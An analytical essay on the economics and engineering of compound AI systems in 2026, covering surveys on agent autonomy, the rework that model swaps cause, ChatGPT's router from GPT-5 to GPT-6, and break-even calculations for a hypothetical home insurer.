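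Pan and colleagues suggest that human approval may last as a deliberate design choice. Their interviews only partly support this. Some reasons for keeping people involved, such as error rates and missing tests, will weaken if models improve and companies build better tests. Limits on what an agent may change depend less on the model's ability, and a company can enforce them without setting the order of the agent's steps in advance.

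*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on VentureBeat's monthly surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were building towards that within a year. In August the figure was 56%. Companies rarely change their release process that quickly, so some of the drop probably comes from a change in who answered. The question also combines what companies already do with what they plan, and plans are easy to revise.

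Limiting an agent's spending takes only ordinary code that counts tokens and stops the loop, not an advance in AI. Yet Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that 21% of companies can't stop an agent's excess spending in real time. The median company runs three platforms for coordinating agents, partly because companies don't trust any one supplier with security and permissions.

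### What a new model breaks

A new leading model comes out every few months, and in principle a company can switch to it by changing one line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on companies that tried, using VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a live system during the past year while keeping the software around it.

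Among those who had swapped models, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% needed over a month. Only 13% found it almost as easy as changing a setting. After the swap, 45% either had to rework the application because performance fell or went back to the old model.

Replacing a model causes trouble because engineers fit their software to the way one model writes, often without noticing. Suppose the home insurer's first drafting model wrote long, rambling replies, so an engineer told it to keep them under 100 words. It still went over the limit whenever it had something important to add. The new model always stays under the limit and leaves out the deadline for an appeal. It also writes "section 14" where the old one wrote "clause 14", so the code that checks quotations against the policy can't find them. A second model reviews the drafts, but its prompt lists the old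 model's typical mistakes, so it misses the new ones.

None of these faults produces an error message, so the insurer will find them only if it has a set of old letters with approved replies to test the system against.

Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. He sees larger differences between harnesses than between the leading models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in pairs.

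A compound system has more parts that may need rework after a model swap. If each of ten stages has a 10% chance of needing rework, and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will need it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A product with a single model and a single prompt has fewer parts to check. But its prompt may contain all the instructions that the compound system spreads over ten stages, and the engineer has to move them all to the new model at once. With separate stages, the insurer can move only the drafting.

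Pan and colleagues found that some teams kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade would have broken existing workflows. Some of the 59% of systems with several models may therefore have them because of delayed upgrades, not because anyone thought a mixture would work best.

Upkeep is a clearer drawback of specialist models. When a company trains a model further on its own examples, the training doesn't carry over to the next model. PayPal trained a small, fast model for a shopping agent. Accuracy improved, but not enough, and the company later decided to do less such training. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, explained that the work takes a specialist team and must be redone for each new model. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed gave the same reason for relying on prompts.

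Specialist models can still be useful where the task stays the same. Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, uses small trained models to match freelancers with jobs and larger general models for open-ended requests. Matching is a repeated, well-defined task, so the company has less reason to replace a model that already does it well.

The VentureBeat survey had no question about which parts companies had to rework, so it can't show whether compound systems take longer to upgrade than single-model products. It does weaken one argument for waiting until models improve before building any structure, because a company that waits will still have prompts, tools and tests to revise when the better model arrives.

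### ChatGPT's router, 2025 to 2026

The best-known attempt to replace a router with a single model is in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described GPT-5 as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it needed tools, and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand.

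Fortune (2025) lists five models behind the name, including small versions of both the fast and the reasoning model. OpenAI already considered the arrangement temporary and planned to "integrate these capabilities into a single model" in the near future.

GPT-5's router malfunctioned on launch day, according to AINews' *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users*. A fault in any router can make good models look bad. OpenAI soon added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that some users suspected the router was sending costly requests to cheaper models. A user who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the question was too hard or the router sent it to the wrong model.

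Within months, OpenAI stopped using the router to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model. According to the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it had trained the fast model to handle these conversations equally well, so in October 2025 it began sending them there for a quicker reply.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped using a router to switch automatically between fast and reasoning models for people on its free and cheapest paid plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, says the router had hurt the number of daily users. Reasoning models can take minutes, and many people didn't want to wait.

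The router had also raised the share of users who used reasoning models, from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If the free users' figures applied to messages, and a reasoned answer cost ten times as much as a quick one, the average free message would have cost about 50% more. So the router may have chosen models well for accuracy and still not have been worth the cost to a company with hundreds of millions of free users.

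Paying users kept automatic switching, but OpenAI moved it into a settings menu in March 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The main menu then offered a choice between Instant, Thinking and Pro.

The merger came in August 2026, a year after the launch. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model now produced both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro users, with a slider to set how much thought went into each reply. OpenAI wanted a higher setting to feel like the same model taking more time, with no change in tone or style.

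For those users, OpenAI had done what it said it would. But the decision the router used to make is now made mostly by the user, with the slider, rather than by the model. Automatic choice remains in some places. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a setting for business customers that lets ChatGPT add more thinking on its own when a user has selected Instant.

ChatGPT, too, still uses several models. In October 2026, GPT-6 Sol took over every level from Instant to Extra High for paying users, but the Pro level runs on GPT-6 Astra, and free users get a smaller model called Luna. ChatGPT may also switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. The Pro level became more of a compound system in October, when OpenAI let it run several agents in parallel on parts of one task.

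OpenAI has since brought routing back in its agents. Dots, which are agents that keep working between conversations, used only GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI introduced them in September 2026. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that they will also use the faster GPT-6.1 Terra, choose a model for each task, and combine several models when needed. OpenAI expects Terra to help it offer dots to more people.

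One trained model can replace two that differ mainly in how long they reason before answering. Merging a large model with a small one is harder, because the small one is useful for being cheap to run. As long as companies sell models of different sizes, a person or a program has to choose between them.

### Savings measured in 2026

The most quoted recent figure for the savings from compound systems, "up to 71%", comes from Gravara and colleagues, who built three research prototypes and compared each with a single model. They report in their abstract that the compound versions came within 2.5 to 4 points of the single models, so the savings involved some loss of accuracy.

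| Task | Compound version | Change in score | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in drone video | Small model on every frame, large model on some | −3.3 points | −71% |
| Answering questions | Search, plus a router between two models | −2.5 points | −27% |
| School mathematics | Small model, vote of four attempts | −4 points | −43% |

The 71% figure is for a vision system with no language model. A small detector runs on a cheap computer near the camera and sends selected frames to a larger model in a data centre. A program then combines the two sets of detections. The large model alone scores 28.8% on a standard measure of detection. The combined system scores 25.5%, which is more than a tenth lower.

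The sums are also small. The large model costs $0.018 per thousand frames, or $1.94 an hour for video at 30 frames per second. The compound version saves about $1.38 of that. A company would recover the cost of building the system quickly with ten thousand drones, but never with only one.

In the mathematics test, the small model matched GPT-4o-mini's 84% accuracy when it used eight votes instead of four, but the saving then seems to disappear. Sixteen votes cost 46 cents per thousand questions, and eight cost half that, about 23 cents. If four votes cost half as much as eight, the 43% saving with four votes implies that GPT-4o-mini cost about 20 cents. The compound version would therefore be slightly more expensive at equal accuracy.

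*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) reports a larger saving on a banking benchmark, with success measured on tasks not used for tuning. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model.

Since only one configuration included routing, the work is evidence for carefully written prompts as well as for compound design. Fitting instructions closely to a cheap model may also slow the next model swap, as Box and PayPal found with other kinds of tuning. The method needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews would first have to build. The 7% covers the cost of running the models but not developer time.

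Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Distillation*, try to reduce that developer time. They argue that hand-written prompts break easily and that extra training takes days and commits a team to one design. They instead give the model examples suited to each request and add a cascade, which uses agreement between repeated answers to decide when a request needs a stronger model. Neither part requires retraining or a new hand-written prompt.

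### Most of an agent's bill is for reading

The text the model reads accounts for about 85% of the cost of a typical agent session, according to figures from the cost-tracking company Vantage cited in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026). At every step, the harness resends the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of the session so far.

Take an agent that starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, works for 20 steps, and adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each one. Over the whole session, the model reads

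20 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 480,000 tokens

If a system takes 20 steps and writes 500 tokens per step, it writes 10,000 tokens in total. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so if the system also reads 480,000 tokens, reading costs $3.84, or 91% of the bill, and writing costs 40 cents. Caching cuts the cost of reading to about 52 cents, which lowers the bill to about 92 cents and reading's share to about 56%.

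Mane advises asking which model each step needs, and keeping the most expensive models for steps that require judgement. Adobe's marketing agent takes a similar approach, using a cheap model to select the relevant material and a larger one to work from it.

Switching models in the middle of a long task can raise costs, though, because one model can't use a cache built for another. Suppose the record has grown to 200,000 tokens. Reading it from the beginning with a cheap model, at 50 cents per million tokens, would cost 10 cents. Fable, with nearly all of the record in its cache, could complete the whole step for about 8 cents. Routing saves most when the cheap model needs only a short extract, which favours separate stages with small inputs over a single conversation that passes from model to model.

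### When the engineering pays for itself

A company that builds a compound system to save money pays for the engineering first and gets the money back one request at a time:

requests to break even = engineering cost / saving per request

For the home insurer in the earlier example, giving Fable 5.2 a customer's whole file of 133,000 tokens costs about $1.08 per letter, including the reply. Suppose a compound version that searches, ranks, drafts and checks costs 8 cents per letter, and building it takes an engineer three months at $20,000 a month. It would save about $1 per letter, so the company would recover the $60,000 building cost after about 60,000 letters, or a year at 5,000 letters a month.

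The compound version also needs upkeep. If its extra stages add $12,000 of work to each model swap, and the insurer swaps models every six months, upkeep costs $2,000 a month. That cuts the monthly saving from $5,000 to $3,000 and moves the break-even point from 12 months to 20.

When model prices fall, the saving shrinks but the engineers' pay stays the same. Fable 5.2 was priced 20% lower at launch than the version it replaced. The table assumes that the costs of both designs change by the same percentage.

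| Model prices | Saving per letter | Letters to break even | Months without upkeep | Months with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the November 2026 cut | $1.25 | 48,000 | 10 | 14 |
| Current | $1.00 | 60,000 | 12 | 20 |
| 20% lower | $0.80 | 75,000 | 15 | 30 |
| 50% lower | $0.50 | 120,000 | 24 | 120 |
| 60% lower | $0.40 | 150,000 | 30 | Never |

Prices can also fall after the insurer has built the system. If they fall steadily, halving every year, the monthly saving starts at $5,000 and keeps shrinking. Without upkeep, the system pays for itself in the twentieth month instead of the twelfth, and its total saving can never exceed about $89,000. With upkeep, the insurer does best to abandon the system after 16 months, when the saving no longer covers the upkeep. By then it has recovered only about $22,000 of its $60,000 outlay.

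A stage that exists only to avoid an expensive model loses value each time that model gets cheaper, and it may never earn back its cost. This is the strongest economic reason to think of some compound systems as temporary. The stage is more likely to pay off for a company that spends heavily on models. If Nambiar's 93% saving held, $60,000 of engineering would take more than five years to pay off at a company that spends $1,000 a month on models, but about three weeks at one that spends $100,000 a month.

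But the price of the best model doesn't always fall. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8. Reading the customer's file would have cost 17 cents on OpenAI's flagship in August 2025 and costs $1.06 on its flagship now. A given level of ability does get cheaper, so an insurer that stays with a model that is good enough will save less from extra stages over time, while one that always moves to the newest flagship may save more.

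At GPT-5's launch, the smallest version, Nano, cost a twenty-fifth as much as the full model. A router can save a lot of money when prices are that far apart and easy requests are common, even if every model later becomes cheaper.

Differences in accuracy can outweigh all of this. Suppose the compound version is wrong 2.5 percentage points more often, the same loss of accuracy as in Gravara and colleagues' question-answering system. If each extra mistake costs $40 in staff time and compensation, that adds $1 per letter and cancels the saving. Conversely, a checker that prevents one wrong reply in a hundred saves 40 cents per letter, several times what the compound version costs to run.

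Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed chose the most capable models they could get, because the cost of running them was negligible compared with the pay of the doctors and senior engineers whose time the agents saved.
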